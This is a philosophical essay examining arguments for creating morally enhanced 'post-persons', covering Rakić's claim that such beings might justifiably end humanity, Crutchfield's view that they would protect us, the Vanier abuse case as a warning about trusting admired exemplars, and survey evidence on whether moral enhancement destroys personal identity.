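Rakić thinks people might understandably refuse to create morally better beings out of fear for themselves and those close to them, though he doesn't think this fear would justify refusing. He suggests that we could wait, or proceed gradually so that we or our immediate descendants become the post-persons. He thinks that if nobody now alive had anything to fear, the remaining worry about our species might be only "species narcissism".

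The first three steps form a valid syllogism, but the alarming conclusions come later and need further premises. For instance, a duty to improve our own judgement does not obviously require us to create someone else with better judgement, any more than a duty to keep fit requires us to raise an athlete. Rakić and Ćirković appeal instead to a duty to help establish a more moral world. This fits the conclusion better, but a world in which post-persons had killed everyone else would be more moral only if step 5 were already correct.

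The syllogism also requires "morally enhanced" to mean the same thing in both premises. If it means that an agent always acts on its moral beliefs, step 2 is true by definition, but we have no reason to accept step 1, because those beliefs could be false.

In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett (1974) uses two people to show that obeying one's conscience can be very different from acting well. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is helping a slave named Jim to escape, and he believes, from everything he has learned about right and wrong, that he is robbing Jim's owner. He sets out to turn Jim in, but when two men hunting runaways ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, he can't go through with it and says the man is white. He despises himself for his weakness. Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the Nazi concentration camps, also felt a conflict between his principles and his sympathies,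 but he acted on his principles despite suffering nausea and stomach convulsions that his doctor attributed to the conflict.

Closing the gap between Huck's moral judgement and his conduct would have sent Jim back to slavery, because Huck believed he ought to turn Jim in. Himmler's conduct, tragically, already matched his judgement closely. Taken literally, Rakić's description of the third rank would fit a Himmler who never wavered, since he could reason morally and would always act on his reasoning.

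The bus example raises another problem, which is that an agent can close the gap between its beliefs and its conduct by lowering its standards. The passenger who takes the seat and is ashamed of himself has such a gap, but Rakić thinks worse of the one who brags about it, who may have no gap because he sees nothing wrong with what he did.

Schaefer (2014), in *Moral Enhancement and Moral Disagreement*, argues that reducing weakness of will usually makes people behave better. When people act against their considered judgement, they typically give less to charity than they think they should, or are less honest. A judgement that weighs all the relevant considerations should also be more reliable than an impulse that ignores most of them. Schaefer regards Huck as an unusual and somewhat contrived case. His argument is plausible for ordinary people, most of whose principles are decent. It is less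 reassuring for an agent with the power to kill everyone, because a single terrible principle could lead it to do so, and a reluctance like Huck's might be the only thing stopping it.

### If enhancement also improves moral understanding

Rakić has a good reply. He never meant enhancement to improve motivation alone. His 2015 article also mentions the ability to understand morality, and Rakić (2017), in *Enhancements*, says explicitly that moral enhancement involves both. He gives the example of Scheherazade, who taught King Shahryar where he had gone wrong and, through his love for her, motivated him to become a better man. The enhancers also wouldn't need to know all the right answers in advance, because they could improve the mental processes that generally make people's moral judgements more reliable, as Schaefer and Savulescu (2016) propose in *Procedural Moral Enhancement*.

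Step 1 is true on this broader definition, but it becomes much harder to tell whether any actual being is a post-person. We could check, at least roughly, whether a being acted on its beliefs, but we would have to rely on our own moral views, or on our confidence in the process that produced it, to judge whether it understood morality better than we do. If an apparently wise being said that humanity ought to die, we might reasonably conclude that the enhancement had failed.

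Ćirković and Katić (2022), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence and moral standing*, use the same three ranks to argue that we should search for morally superior aliens, who could give us a moral education. They define superior status by advanced moral reasoning and consistent action, and concede that it "may or may not" imply superior moral knowledge. If superior status doesn't imply such knowledge, step 4 loses its support, because that status alone would not be a reason to accept a being's judgement.

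Even a being with much better moral understanding could be wrong about a particular question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that post-persons answer 99 per cent of yes-or-no moral questions correctly, that humans answer 90 per cent correctly, and that their mistakes are independent. Post-persons would then be right in eleven out of every twelve disagreements. It would usually make sense to defer to them, but the one in which humans are right could be about whether to kill everyone. Schaefer says that better moral processes in general tend towards good outcomes but don't give the best result every time. To justify the words "by necessity" in step 5, Rakić would need post-persons who are never wrong when humans are right. Since nobody could undo the extermination of humanity, even a one-in-twelve chance of a mistake would be far too high.

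Post-persons might also disagree with one another. Rakić and Ćirković accept that citizens have different moral values, and expect them to form associations with different programmes of moral education. If one programme produced post-persons who thought humanity should die and another produced some who thought it should live, we would have to accept both judgements under step 4.

### What "morally better" could mean

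So far the argument has assumed that moral questions have right answers. Moral realists think that moral claims can be true or false and that some are true, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism*, realism requires nothing more. Many realists add that moral truth does not depend on what anyone cares about. If they are right, a morally better being knows this truth more accurately and acts on it, and it could turn out that humanity ought to die, however much we hate the idea. Rakić's conclusion is at least coherent on this view.

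Human values could still be evidence about what is true. Schaefer argues that realists have to treat their own basic moral intuitions as generally reliable, and that they have no good reason to think other people's are less so. If so, the widespread intuition that exterminating humanity would be terrible should count for a lot. Realists would also have to use intuitions of this kind to work out which beings were morally better, so it would be strange to ignore those intuitions as soon as the chosen beings disagreed with them.

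If "morally better" instead means better by the values that humans hold, or would hold after careful reflection, then a being that rejected all of those values could not be morally better than us, however clever it was. A morally better being might still notice implications of our values that we had missed. But a good argument for ending humanity would have to show that something we care about, such as preventing suffering, outweighs everything else by our own standards.

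The standard might also vary with the speaker. Bennett comes close to this view when he says that by a "bad morality" he can only mean one whose principles he deeply disapproves of. Post-persons could then truthfully call themselves better while we truthfully denied it, because each group would be applying its own standards. Their approval of our extinction would give us no reason to approve of it.

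Schaefer also considers the philosopher J. L. Mackie's error theory, the theory that nothing is really right or wrong and that people who think otherwise are mistaken. If that is true, improving someone's moral understanding would mean helping them to see it. Post-persons who understood it perfectly would have no moral reason to kill us or to spare us, so how they treated us would depend on what they wanted.

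### Moral superiority without service to human interests

On Rakić's view, a being could be morally superior to humans without serving human interests at all. Rakić and Ćirković write that if post-persons did seriously jeopardise mere persons, "they would be morally justified in doing so". Even killing everyone would not count against their moral superiority. The deductive argument therefore can't reassure anyone who wants to know whether successors would look after humans, because it justifies whatever the successors decide. Only the inductive argument could offer that reassurance, and it relies on post-persons having something like human scruples and gratitude.

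Rakić and Ćirković suggest some safeguards, saying that acceptable moral enhancement should include a long-term perspective and respect for people's autonomy and liberty. An agent with that respect would be very unlikely to exterminate people who wanted to live. But respect for liberty is a value that many humans already hold, and the designers would have to include it on purpose.

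## The argument that morally better beings would serve our interests

Crutchfield offers a more self-interested reason than Rakić's for creating moral post-persons, which is that they would look after us. He calls the plan a "self-help strategy". It doesn't depend on post-persons feeling grateful to their makers, because he thinks we can predict how they would behave by looking at the best people we know. His argument runs roughly as follows:

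1. Moral post-persons would be at least as good as the morally best humans, whom he calls moral exemplars.
2. Moral exemplars put other people's interests before their own, and this is a large part of what makes them so good.
3. So moral post-persons would put others' interests, including ours, before their own.
4. They would also be better placed than we are to prevent disasters from climate change, weapons of mass destruction or out-of-control AI.
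5. We should pursue our own interests, and we ought to prevent very bad things if we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. (The second part comes from the philosopher Peter Singer.)
6. So we should create moral post-persons.

Agar fears that post-persons would use us in medical experiments. Crutchfield replies that beings who did this for their own benefit would be worse than our exemplars, and so would not be moral post-persons. This is true by his definition, but we therefore can't use his argument to tell whether any particular enhancement would produce moral post-persons, a question he leaves for another occasion. Replying to a related paper he co-wrote, Colgrove, McAllister and Rea point out in *Moral Enhancement, Acquired Virtue, and Theism* that nobody can yet have evidence that a moral enhancement pill would reduce suffering, because no such pill exists.

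### How we pick out the best people

Crutchfield takes his account of exemplars from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who builds a moral theory on the emotion of admiration. In *Moral exemplars in theory and practice*, Zagzebski (2013) starts with an analogy to gold. For thousands of years nobody knew gold's atomic structure, but people could point to a piece of it and use the word "gold" to mean anything made of the same stuff. She thinks we can likewise point to Confucius or St Francis and use "a good person" to mean anyone like that. We can then study such people to learn what makes them good.

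Zagzebski identifies exemplars as the people we still admire after reflection. Someone who admires a charming colleague may stop after learning how he treats his staff. She then defines other moral terms by reference to exemplars. For instance, a virtue is a trait we admire in them, and a good life is one they desire.

According to Crutchfield, who draws on Zagzebski's 2017 book, we admire what comes from a person's own mind more than what external causes make her do, and acquired traits more than inborn temperament. Among acquired motives, we admire concern for others more than self-interest. Step 2 depends on this last claim.

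One example is Leopold Socha, a sewer inspector and former thief in Lvov, in occupied Poland. When the Nazis cleared the ghetto there in May 1943, some Jews escaped into the sewers. Socha brought them food and medicine for over a year, along with games, prayer books and candles for the Sabbath. They paid him at first, but he soon came to see saving them as his mission. He could have kept their money and claimed a reward for betraying them. When they came out in July 1944, furnished rooms he had arranged were waiting for them.

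Nearly everyone would admire Socha, and few neighbours would be more helpful to people in serious trouble. But not all exemplars are like him. Zagzebski also mentions the ancient Greek heroes and the polar explorer Robert Falcon Scott, and she concedes that exemplars may share no deep psychological structure. People admire Scott for what he endured, and a post-person like him might spend its life exploring the outer planets without benefiting us.

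Crutchfield says he doesn't need Zagzebski's theory, as long as exemplars actually put others first. That is fair, but he is then choosing exemplars by a particular human value, concern for others, which many admired heroes have lacked.

### Whose interests would come first

Post-persons who put others first could still put other post-persons before humans, since they would have one another to care about as well as us. A post-person doctor seeking a cure for a disease that kills other post-persons might experiment on humans without gaining anything from it herself. Many scientists who experiment on monkeys do it for the sake of human patients. Crutchfield accuses Agar of assuming that post-persons would favour their own interests over ours, but devotion to other post-persons could lead to the same experiments.

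Crutchfield considers whether post-persons might care only about their equals. Socha risked his life for other people, but perhaps he would not have done so for chimpanzees. Crutchfield answers that agents with higher moral status care about a wider range of beings. Dogs look out for very few others and chimpanzees for somewhat more, while some humans devote their lives to animals. Post-persons should therefore care about us more than we care about chimpanzees. He adds that if they went looking for others to help, we would be an easy choice because we need so much help.

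This widening of concern has not made humans safe for other animals to live with. Humans care about more kinds of being than any other species does, yet they also run factory farms and animal laboratories. An agent can care about many beings and still rank them, and those it ranks lowest may do badly. The appeal to need could also work against us. Animals on factory farms need help more urgently than most people do, and they need it because of what humans do to them, so a post-person with Socha's courage might decide to rescue them from us.

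It also matters how far exemplars put others first. Crutchfield writes that they give others' interests more weight than their own, or treat them as in some sense prior, but these have different consequences. A being that gave our interests absolute priority would always put them before its own. If it only gave them extra weight, its choice would depend on how much each side had to lose. In the burning building, suppose the post-person with 400 years to lose can save either itself or the mere person with 40. If it counted each of our years as five of its own, it would save itself, because the mere person's 40 years would count as only 200. It would save the mere person only if it counted each of our years as more than ten of its own.

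Giving human interests absolute priority would protect us better, but it is not obviously admirable. We would think it foolish to die to save a stranger's umbrella, and we might think the same of a post-person who gave up centuries of life to spare a human a headache.

### Costs to the unenhanced and to freedom

Even very generous post-persons might make life worse for everyone else. Crutchfield discusses an objection from Alfred Archer, who argues that what people praise and blame depends on how others normally behave. If many people became much kinder, ordinary kindness would earn less praise and ordinary selfishness more blame. That would burden anyone left unenhanced, because people dislike blame and want to deserve praise.

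Crutchfield answers that praise and blame also depend on what someone is able to do, so post-persons and mere persons would be held to separate standards. We already treat small children similarly, since nobody blames them for failing to behave like adults. But adults might resent post-persons who excused them as if they were small children. The answer also doesn't address people who become somewhat kinder but remain persons. They would belong to the same class as the unenhanced and would raise the standard for everyone in it.

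Crutchfield argues that if nobody could be morally better than Socha, we should try to produce more people like him, since a world full of such exemplars would still serve our interests better than the present one. This is the most secure part of his case, because it requires only what some humans have already achieved. People like Socha would also have the same moral status as the rest of us, so Agar's worry about higher status would not arise.

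Another difficulty is that enhanced beings might not have acquired their virtues by their own efforts, as exemplars do. Crutchfield thinks that someone who chose enhancement out of a deep desire to be better might count as having done so. He also says that how they acquired their virtues makes no difference to the people who benefit. Similarly, a baseball player on steroids still hits home runs, even though he may deserve less admiration.

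Harris's objection that there is no virtue in doing what you must is more serious. He supports it by quoting Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says that he made humans "free to fall". If Harris is right, a plan to create beings who cannot do wrong might sacrifice something comparable in moral importance to the disasters they would prevent, and step 5 would not support the plan.

Crutchfield doubts that being compelled to help would remove a post-person's freedom. Even if it did, he thinks a Socha who can't help saving the children in the sewer is obviously better than one who is free to leave them there and does. He also thinks post-persons should judge how much their freedom matters, since they would be the ones to lose it.

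Crutchfield's comparison leaves out the real Socha, who was free to walk away but didn't. Harris can agree that a compelled rescue is better than no rescue and still hold that a free rescue is better than either. But from the children's point of view, Crutchfield seems to be right, because they need a rescuer far more than they need him to have free will.

Compulsion causes a different problem for Crutchfield's argument. Colgrove and colleagues imagine a robot that clamps itself to someone's neck, takes over the nerves and muscles, and makes the person pull a drowning child out of a pond. The child is safe, but they say the person has not acted at all. Crutchfield predicts what post-persons would do from what exemplars do, and exemplars act from their own concern for others, which responds to what those others need. Someone under the robot's control does whatever its designer arranged. If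 post-persons were like that, our safety would depend on their designers' foresight and intentions, and we could infer very little from Socha's example.

### If post-persons did not resemble our exemplars

Beings as different from us as post-persons might have quite different moral capacities, and perhaps no concern for others' interests. Crutchfield replies that the best humans must have more moral capacities in common with post-persons than other humans do. If post-persons were totally unlike the people we admire, we would have been wrong about who the best people were, and probably about what moral behaviour is. He thinks this would make creating post-persons even more important, because we would need them to correct us. He says the same about the possibility that true exemplars put themselves first.

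The best humans are only a weak guide to how post-persons would behave, though they may well resemble post-persons more than the rest of us do. The best chess player in a primary school plays more like a grandmaster than her classmates do, but watching her would be a poor way to predict a grandmaster's moves.

The rest of the reply gives up the prediction. Crutchfield expects post-persons to promote our interests because our exemplars promote the interests of others. If we were wrong about our exemplars, we would have no idea whether true morality requires powerful beings to look after us. It might require them to favour whoever can enjoy life most. We would then have reason to create post-persons only if we wanted morality to prevail whatever it required, which is Rakić's position. Creating them would no longer be a self-help strategy, at least as far as we understand our interests.

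Crutchfield could reply that post-persons would still serve our true interests, which we may understand as badly as we understand morality. But he would need a reason to think that the corrected morality would give those interests any priority. Socha's example could not supply one, because if our morality were that mistaken, we would have been wrong to admire him. The reply also means that nothing post-persons did could count against creating them. Crutchfield could treat their rescuing us as confirmation of his prediction, and their experimenting on us as evidence of how badly our morality had needed correction.

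Zagzebski's theory makes the reply even harder to accept. She allows that we can be mistaken about a particular exemplar, but denies that we could be mistaken about most of them, just as we can't be mistaken that most of what we call water is water. If another group regularly pointed to brutal, greedy and envious people as good, she would say they meant something different by "good". On her account, post-persons who had nothing in common with our exemplars would be good only in some other sense of the word. They would not have discovered that we were wrong about goodness, and it is unclear why we should want to create them. Crutchfield can drop her theory, but then he needs another explanation of how we know who the exemplars are.

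His reply works much better for smaller corrections. Zagzebski notes that when attitudes towards race changed, some features of the people we recognise as exemplars changed too, though by no means all. Post-persons could correct us in a similar way and still have most of what we admire in Socha. But they would support step 3 only if they kept Socha's concern for people who could do little for him in return. So the prediction that they would serve our interests depends on their sharing at least one human value.

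### Help that we do not want

Crutchfield expects post-persons to prevent disasters and thinks they could also help us flourish. Our lives would be better if we had less bias and chronic disease, did not worry about our next meal, and made better decisions about political systems and the distribution of resources. He says we could carry on promoting our own interests as we do now, but post-persons may intervene when we undermine our interests while thinking we are promoting them.

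That exception could cover a large part of life, since people smoke, marry badly and vote for governments that make them poorer. Someone about to drink poison by mistake would welcome being stopped, because he already wants not to be poisoned. But if a mountaineer has no false beliefs about the risks of her next climb, a post-person who stopped her would have to claim to know better than she does what makes her life good.

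Zagzebski defines a good life as one that exemplars desire, which might seem to support that claim. If post-persons are the best exemplars, then a life they did not desire would not be good for us, however much we enjoyed it. Zagzebski does not draw this conclusion, and she thinks there may be many different ways of being a good person. Even so, few people would want a saint to decide whether they spend an evening watching football or volunteering.

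Buchanan was more optimistic in a 2012 reply to DeGrazia. He thought highly moral post-persons would presumably understand how attached we are to running our own lives, and that this understanding would limit their paternalism. It probably would if they respected self-determination as well as caring about welfare. But step 2 does not guarantee such respect, because people can put others' interests first and still be bossy, as many loving parents are.

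### Jean Vanier

Crutchfield's example of someone who helps people to flourish is Jean Vanier, another of Zagzebski's exemplars. In 1964, Vanier founded L'Arche, a network of communities in which people with and without intellectual disabilities live together.

In February 2020 L'Arche published the results of an inquiry it had commissioned from outside investigators. L'Arche International's *Summary Report* (2020) concluded, on the balance of probabilities, that Vanier had engaged in manipulative sexual relationships with at least six women between 1970 and 2005. None of the women had disabilities. Some had come to him for spiritual guidance, and he often justified his conduct in mystical terms. The inquiry also found that he had known since the 1950s about similar abuse by his mentor, the priest Thomas Philippe, whom the Catholic Church convicted in 1956. In public statements in 2015 and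 2016, Vanier had essentially denied knowing about it.

A commission of researchers then spent two years on the case, searching archives and holding 119 interviews with 89 people. The L'Arche Study Commission's *Abuse and psychological coercion* (2023) identifies 25 women whose relationships with Vanier, between 1952 and 2019, included a sexual act or intimate gesture. The commission assumed the real number was higher. Some of the people who described such relationships to the commission called themselves victims or survivors, and others said they had been consenting partners.

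Zagzebski's book came out before these findings, and Crutchfield's article appeared in the same year as the first of them. Neither writer was unusually gullible, as one of the women said that hundreds of people adored Vanier "like a living Saint". People's admiration for him survived decades of reflection because they did not have the evidence that mattered. Brooks, Coates and Gulliford (2021), in *The use of biographical narratives in exemplarist moral education*, warn that people learn about exemplars largely through stories of their lives, which are selective and can conceal as much as they reveal. Relying on experts would not have helped much either. The L'Arche Study Commission remarks that even highly competent theologians never questioned the substance of what Vanier taught.

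One bad exemplar does not refute Zagzebski's theory. People who stopped admiring Vanier did so when they learned that he had exploited women who trusted him, so they were still judging him by his concern for others. His exposure even supports part of Crutchfield's view. It does little to undermine the value of concern for others, though it gives us good reason to doubt that we can recognise who has it.

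This matters for anyone who hopes to choose a successor's values by copying people they admire. Suppose designers in 2015 had wanted to create beings with Vanier's character. If they had copied the man, they would have copied his secrecy and manipulation along with his devotion. His public image would have been a better model, but only because it expressed values they already held and could have written down without him.

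Other critics raise related objections to the method. Wilson and Watson, in *Review Essay*, see the fact that admiration can be mistaken as an important challenge for Zagzebski. *On the Limitations of Moral Exemplarism* adds that a society's prevailing values strongly influence whom its members admire, so a generation that relied on admiration might pass on its own blind spots. According to *Moral Exemplarity* (2024), Zagzebski's account of how "good person" gets its meaning creates the uncertainty about exemplars that she wanted it to prevent.

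At L'Arche, admiration also helped the abuse continue. The commission found that women who were convinced of their abuser's superiority did not question the touching or the reasons he gave for it. One wrote that she didn't stop Vanier "because his motives are good". Another had thought the problem lay with her because she lacked the right spirituality. Some came to believe that the abuser's needs came before their own.

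Crutchfield's reply about unfamiliar post-persons would encourage a similar attitude, because if their conduct appalled us, we would have to conclude that our own moral judgement was at fault. He could fairly say that real post-persons would deserve this trust and that Vanier did not. But Vanier's admirers also believed they were dealing with someone morally far above them. People who could not follow a post-person's reasoning would find it hard to tell a real one from a fraud.

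According to the commission, people who broke free of Vanier's influence said they were helped by institutions that could challenge his decisions and by spiritual support from outside L'Arche. Vanier himself had taught that limits on a leader's power depended mainly on the leader's own openness and humility. The commission also thinks that checks by public authorities and the presence of outside professionals helped stop the secret group around Philippe from growing. Humans living with post-persons would want similar protection, but it might be hard to arrange if the post-persons were much cleverer than anyone assigned to check on them.

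The commission concluded that the founders wanted to reunite around Philippe but also sincerely intended to devote themselves to people with disabilities. Its findings do not discredit the many volunteers whom Crutchfield admires alongside Vanier. But Vanier's case shows that an agent can devote decades to one group of people while exploiting members of another. So even if post-persons were kind to others, humans would need to know how post-persons treated humans in particular.

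### The danger of partial enhancement

Moral enhancement might produce many beings with both great virtues and serious faults before it produced any excellent ones. In his 2012 reply, Buchanan said that post-persons might benefit us greatly if they had an enlightened view of our interests and felt obliged to promote them. But he added that we would also have to avoid a transitional phase of beings whose moral enhancement was so inadequate that they were dangerous to mere persons.

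Crutchfield's argument concerns beings who are already at least as good as exemplars, so it does not cover the phase when beings are only partly enhanced. A partly enhanced being might become much better at understanding people before it cared about them any more than we do. It might become more devoted to its own group without becoming fairer to outsiders, as happened to some extent in the oxytocin experiments. Or it might be as compassionate as Socha but badly wrong about what would help, and powerful enough to impose its mistakes on everyone.

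Small risks of this kind would add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it took ten rounds of enhancement to reach excellent beings, and that each round had a 2 per cent chance of producing beings who did us lasting harm. The chance of such harm over all ten rounds would be about 18 per cent. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how likely we are to ruin ourselves without help. Someone as worried about unenhanced humans as Persson and Savulescu are might accept it, but someone more hopeful should probably refuse.

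Going slowly would at least give people a chance to notice faults and stop. But they might take decades to notice faults as well hidden as Vanier's, and after a few rounds, the people in charge of the next one might themselves be only partly enhanced.

Enhancing everyone at once would avoid leaving mere persons at the mercy of post-persons. But Crutchfield points out that there would then be no mere persons whose interests post-persons could promote, and he suggests that a world with some mere persons might be better. He has also argued elsewhere that moral enhancement can be disruptive enough to change someone's identity. If he is right, people who accepted it out of self-interest might not survive to benefit from it.

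## When moral enhancement changes the person who receives it

Suppose a doctor offers a selfish man a treatment that would make him far more generous, honest and fair. His neighbours would probably urge him to accept. It is less clear that he would benefit, since he might give away his savings and lose his old friends. *Moral enhancement and the good life* (Zohny, 2018) considers the view that an enhancement is a change that tends to improve a person's well-being. On that view, a treatment that improved someone's motives but made his life worse would count as a disability.

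Suppose the treatment would also bring a lot of happiness to whoever left the hospital afterwards. The man might still ask whether that person would be him.

### Crutchfield's argument that enhancement can kill

In some cases it would not be, according to Crutchfield (2018) in *Moral Enhancement Can Kill*. He starts from what the psychologist Nina Strohminger and the philosopher Shaun Nichols call the essential moral self hypothesis. It holds that moral traits, such as honesty, compassion or racism, matter more to who someone is than any other feature of the mind. His argument runs as follows:

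1. A person's moral traits are essential to being that person.
2. An enhancement could replace all of someone's moral traits at once. A woman, S, might have a hundred moral traits before the treatment and a hundred different ones after it.
3. The person who exists afterwards is therefore not S, even if she has S's memories and believes that she is S.
4. S no longer exists, so she has died.
5. Whoever gave her the treatment therefore killed her.

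Crutchfield adds that it would be murder if they did it intentionally and without justification. He argues that S died even though S's heart never stopped beating, because otherwise two people would now be alive in one body. Even if only bodies live and die, S would still have lost everything that makes death bad for a person.

Step 2 describes an enhancement that replaces a person's traits completely, which would be strange for most people. They already have many good traits, and a treatment meant to improve them would keep or strengthen those. Complete replacement makes more sense for someone with hardly any good traits, and Crutchfield's most realistic victims are of this kind. One is a psychopath who is cured against his will. Another is a Texan named Leslie, whose 2017 obituary listed abusing his family among his hobbies. Crutchfield accepts that most people would probably keep enough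 of their traits to survive even a compulsory programme.

He also thinks that volunteers may survive. A volunteer presumably wants to be a better person, and this desire is a moral trait that could last through the treatment. If the treatment removed the desire, volunteering would plausibly be suicide. But on this account the volunteer survives because the desire lasts, and consent matters little. Someone who wanted to be better would keep the same desire if their government secretly put the drug in the water supply. One trait out of a hundred is also a weak basis for survival, especially a trait that so many people share.

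Gradual change makes it hard to say when, if ever, S dies. Replacing one of her hundred traits would not end her life, and neither, it seems, would replacing one more, yet after a hundred replacements none of the original traits is left. Crutchfield suggests that there may be an exact point at which S dies, though nobody can know where it is. The answer may instead depend on who is judging. A colleague who knew S for her compassion might be right that she is no longer the same person, while her family, who see other traits that have not changed, might be right that she is. This is a believable account of how people talk, but S could not use it to decide whether to fear the treatment, because she can't be dead to her colleague and alive to her family in the sense that matters to her.

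### How people judge changes in moral character

The evidence for step 1 comes from surveys. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, ran five online studies with American participants. Four of them compared moral traits with memories:

| What participants imagined | Participants | What they rated | Moral traits | Memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient loses one mental capacity after a partial brain transplant | 148 | Disagreement that he is "still Jim" (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 3.7 |
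| A pill removes one trait | 209 | How much the person changes (0 to 100) | 60.7 | 39.2 |
| A soul moves into a new body | 318 | Agreement that the trait moves with it (1 to 7) | 4.73 | 4.21 |
| An old friend has changed over forty years | 79 | Effect on his true self (0 to 100) | 62.3 | 36.1 |

In the transplant study, a patient whose mind had not changed scored 2.3, and one who could no longer recognise objects scored 2.7. In the remaining study, 118 people chose which of two traits was more likely to survive reincarnation. They picked honesty in 89 per cent of the trials that included it, and intelligence in 38 per cent.

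The pill study is the most relevant to enhancement because some of its imaginary pills would make people better. Participants thought that removing psychopathy would change a person by 73.6 per cent, compared with 64.3 per cent for removing empathy, so curing someone could apparently seem as disruptive as harming them.

The general pattern seems solid. FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a successful one by Feldman and Wong in 2025. Everett, Skorburg and Livingston, in *Me, My (Moral) Self, and I*, report that other researchers have found the pattern among children aged eight to ten, Buddhist monks in India, and relatives of people with degenerative brain diseases. Psychopaths are the only exception they know of. This is a problem for Crutchfield, because the people most likely to undergo a complete change may not think that they would cease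 to exist if they lost their moral traits.

Researchers have also tested whether people's judgments of identity depend on whether the change is for better or worse. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the head of a railway worker named Phineas Gage, who survived but reportedly became so unpleasant that his friends said he was "no longer Gage". Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, gave 140 people one of two versions of the story. In one, a kind Phineas became cruel, and in the other, a cruel Phineas became kind. Participants then rated whether they agreed more with someone who thinks Phineas is the same person with some changes (1) or someone who thinks the original Phineas no longer exists (7). The average was 3.26 when Phineas got worse and 2.61 when he improved. On average, participants leaned towards seeing him as the same person in both versions,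 but more strongly when he improved.

The gap was wider in a later experiment in *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*, where Tobia described a man named John whose character changes after brain surgery. Tobia asked whether the patient was still John and could therefore order researchers to destroy the data they had collected about him. Responses averaged 3.80 for decline and 2.77 for improvement. A study in *Addiction, Identity, Morality* found the same asymmetry when a man became morally better or worse by starting or stopping a drug. However, *Investigating the Moral Self* reports work by Prinz and Nichols in which moral improvement, like moral decline, disrupted judged identity more than memory loss did.

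### What these judgements can show

"The same person" can mean someone with the same character or the same individual. When people say that a friend is not the same person after a year abroad, they mean that her character has changed, though she is still the same individual. If you met one twin on Tuesday and the other on Wednesday, you met two individuals. Crutchfield's argument requires the second meaning, and the survey questions are not clearly about it.

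Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues, in *One—But Not the Same*, repeated Tobia's first experiment, analysed responses from 268 people and got nearly the same averages, 3.32 for decline and 2.65 for improvement. They then asked how many people the story described, not counting Art, Bart and the doctors. About 92 per cent answered "one" when Phineas got worse, and 93 per cent when he improved. When they retested the transplant story, participants again agreed less that the patient was "still Jim" when he had no moral conscience, but 93 per cent of them counted only one person. That compared with 86 per cent when nothing about his mind had changed, a difference that was not statistically significant.

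These results are a serious problem for step 1. Crutchfield considers the objection that ordinary people might be wrong about identity, and replies that nobody can observe identity directly, so ordinary beliefs are a good place to start. But most of the people Schwenkler's team asked did not believe that a complete moral reversal replaces one person with another. If Crutchfield defers to ordinary belief, he should probably conclude that S survives.

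Everett and colleagues argue that such ratings reflect more than similarity. In their experiments, participants imagined a brain transplant between a partner and a stranger, and chose which of the two resulting patients to save or care for. Participants felt weaker duties to the patient with their partner's brain if that patient had lost all moral conscience than if he or she had lost all memories. The duties people owe a partner are supposed to depend on who the partner is, so the researchers infer that participants thought the partner's identity had been disrupted. But people may instead feel they owe less to a partner who has stopped caring about anyone, just as many people leave a spouse who has become cruel while still believing that he or she is the person they married.

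These judgements also depend on the values of the person judging. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two earlier studies with 803 Americans, who rated how far a change in someone had brought out that person's true self, meaning the deepest part of who they are. On a nine-point scale, liberals gave changes in a liberal direction an average of 6.11 and changes in a conservative direction 4.89. Conservatives gave them 5.57 and 6.63 respectively. Someone who designs a moral enhancement will presumably approve of the values it produces, and so will be inclined to think it has brought out the recipients' true selves, though the recipients' old friends might disagree.

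The surveys show that people care a great deal about whether someone's moral character lasts, even when they have no doubt that the person is still alive. They do not show that moral enhancement kills the person who receives it.

### Parfit on continuity and connectedness

The philosopher Derek Parfit's account of personal identity can make sense of this concern. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argues that what matters when people care about their own futures is how they are psychologically related to the people they will become, rather than strict identity.

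The two relations he means are connectedness and continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as memories, intentions and traits, and it is strong if there are at least half as many as normally hold from one day to the next. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid imagined a boy flogged for robbing an orchard, who later captured an enemy flag as a young officer and eventually became a general. The officer remembered the flogging and the general remembered capturing the flag, but the general had forgotten the flogging. In terms of memory, the general is continuous with the boy but not directly connected to him.

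Values can fade in the same way. Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that he will change his mind, he signs a document giving it away, which he can't revoke without his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks, and tells her, "I regard my ideals as essential to me." If he asks her in middle age to revoke the document, she may feel that she made her promise to the young man and the older one can't release her from it. The older man is continuous with the younger one but has lost the ideals the younger one cared about most.

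Even this reaction depends partly on the direction of change. Tobia gave 140 people either Parfit's story or a reversed version, in which a young anti-socialist later wants to give the land away. On the scale from Art to Bart, where lower numbers mean more agreement that the older man is the same person and can release his wife, Parfit's version scored 3.63 and the reversed version scored 2.85.

A series of small enhancements can preserve continuity while removing most of the connectedness between a person's first and last stages. Suppose a man keeps 95 per cent of his current values at each enhancement. If each step also removes 5 per cent of whatever original values remain, he will have about 49 per cent of them after fourteen steps and less than 10 per cent after forty-five.

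Losses need not compound like this. If the man has a hundred values and each step replaces five, he could keep ninety-five of the originals forever if every later step replaced only the five newest values. If every step replaced five originals instead, he would have fewer than half of them left after the eleventh step and none after the twentieth. To know how much of himself would last, he would therefore have to ask which values the enhancements changed as well as how many.

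### McMahan's time-relative interests

In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), McMahan argues that the strength of someone's present interest in a future benefit depends on how closely connections of this kind link them to the future self who would enjoy it. He calls such interests time-relative. This helps him explain why most people think it is worse for a woman of twenty to die than for a newborn baby, though the baby loses more years. The baby has hardly any psychological connection to the adult it would have become.

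McMahan thinks a person survives as long as enough of the same brain can still produce consciousness, even if she loses all her values. S would therefore survive Crutchfield's swap, but she might have little self-interested reason to look forward to her life afterward. McMahan imagines a twenty-year-old with a disease that will be fatal within five years. A treatment would give the patient about sixty more happy years, but it would also erase all the patient's memories and radically change their character and values. McMahan thinks most of us would at least doubt that taking it was wise.

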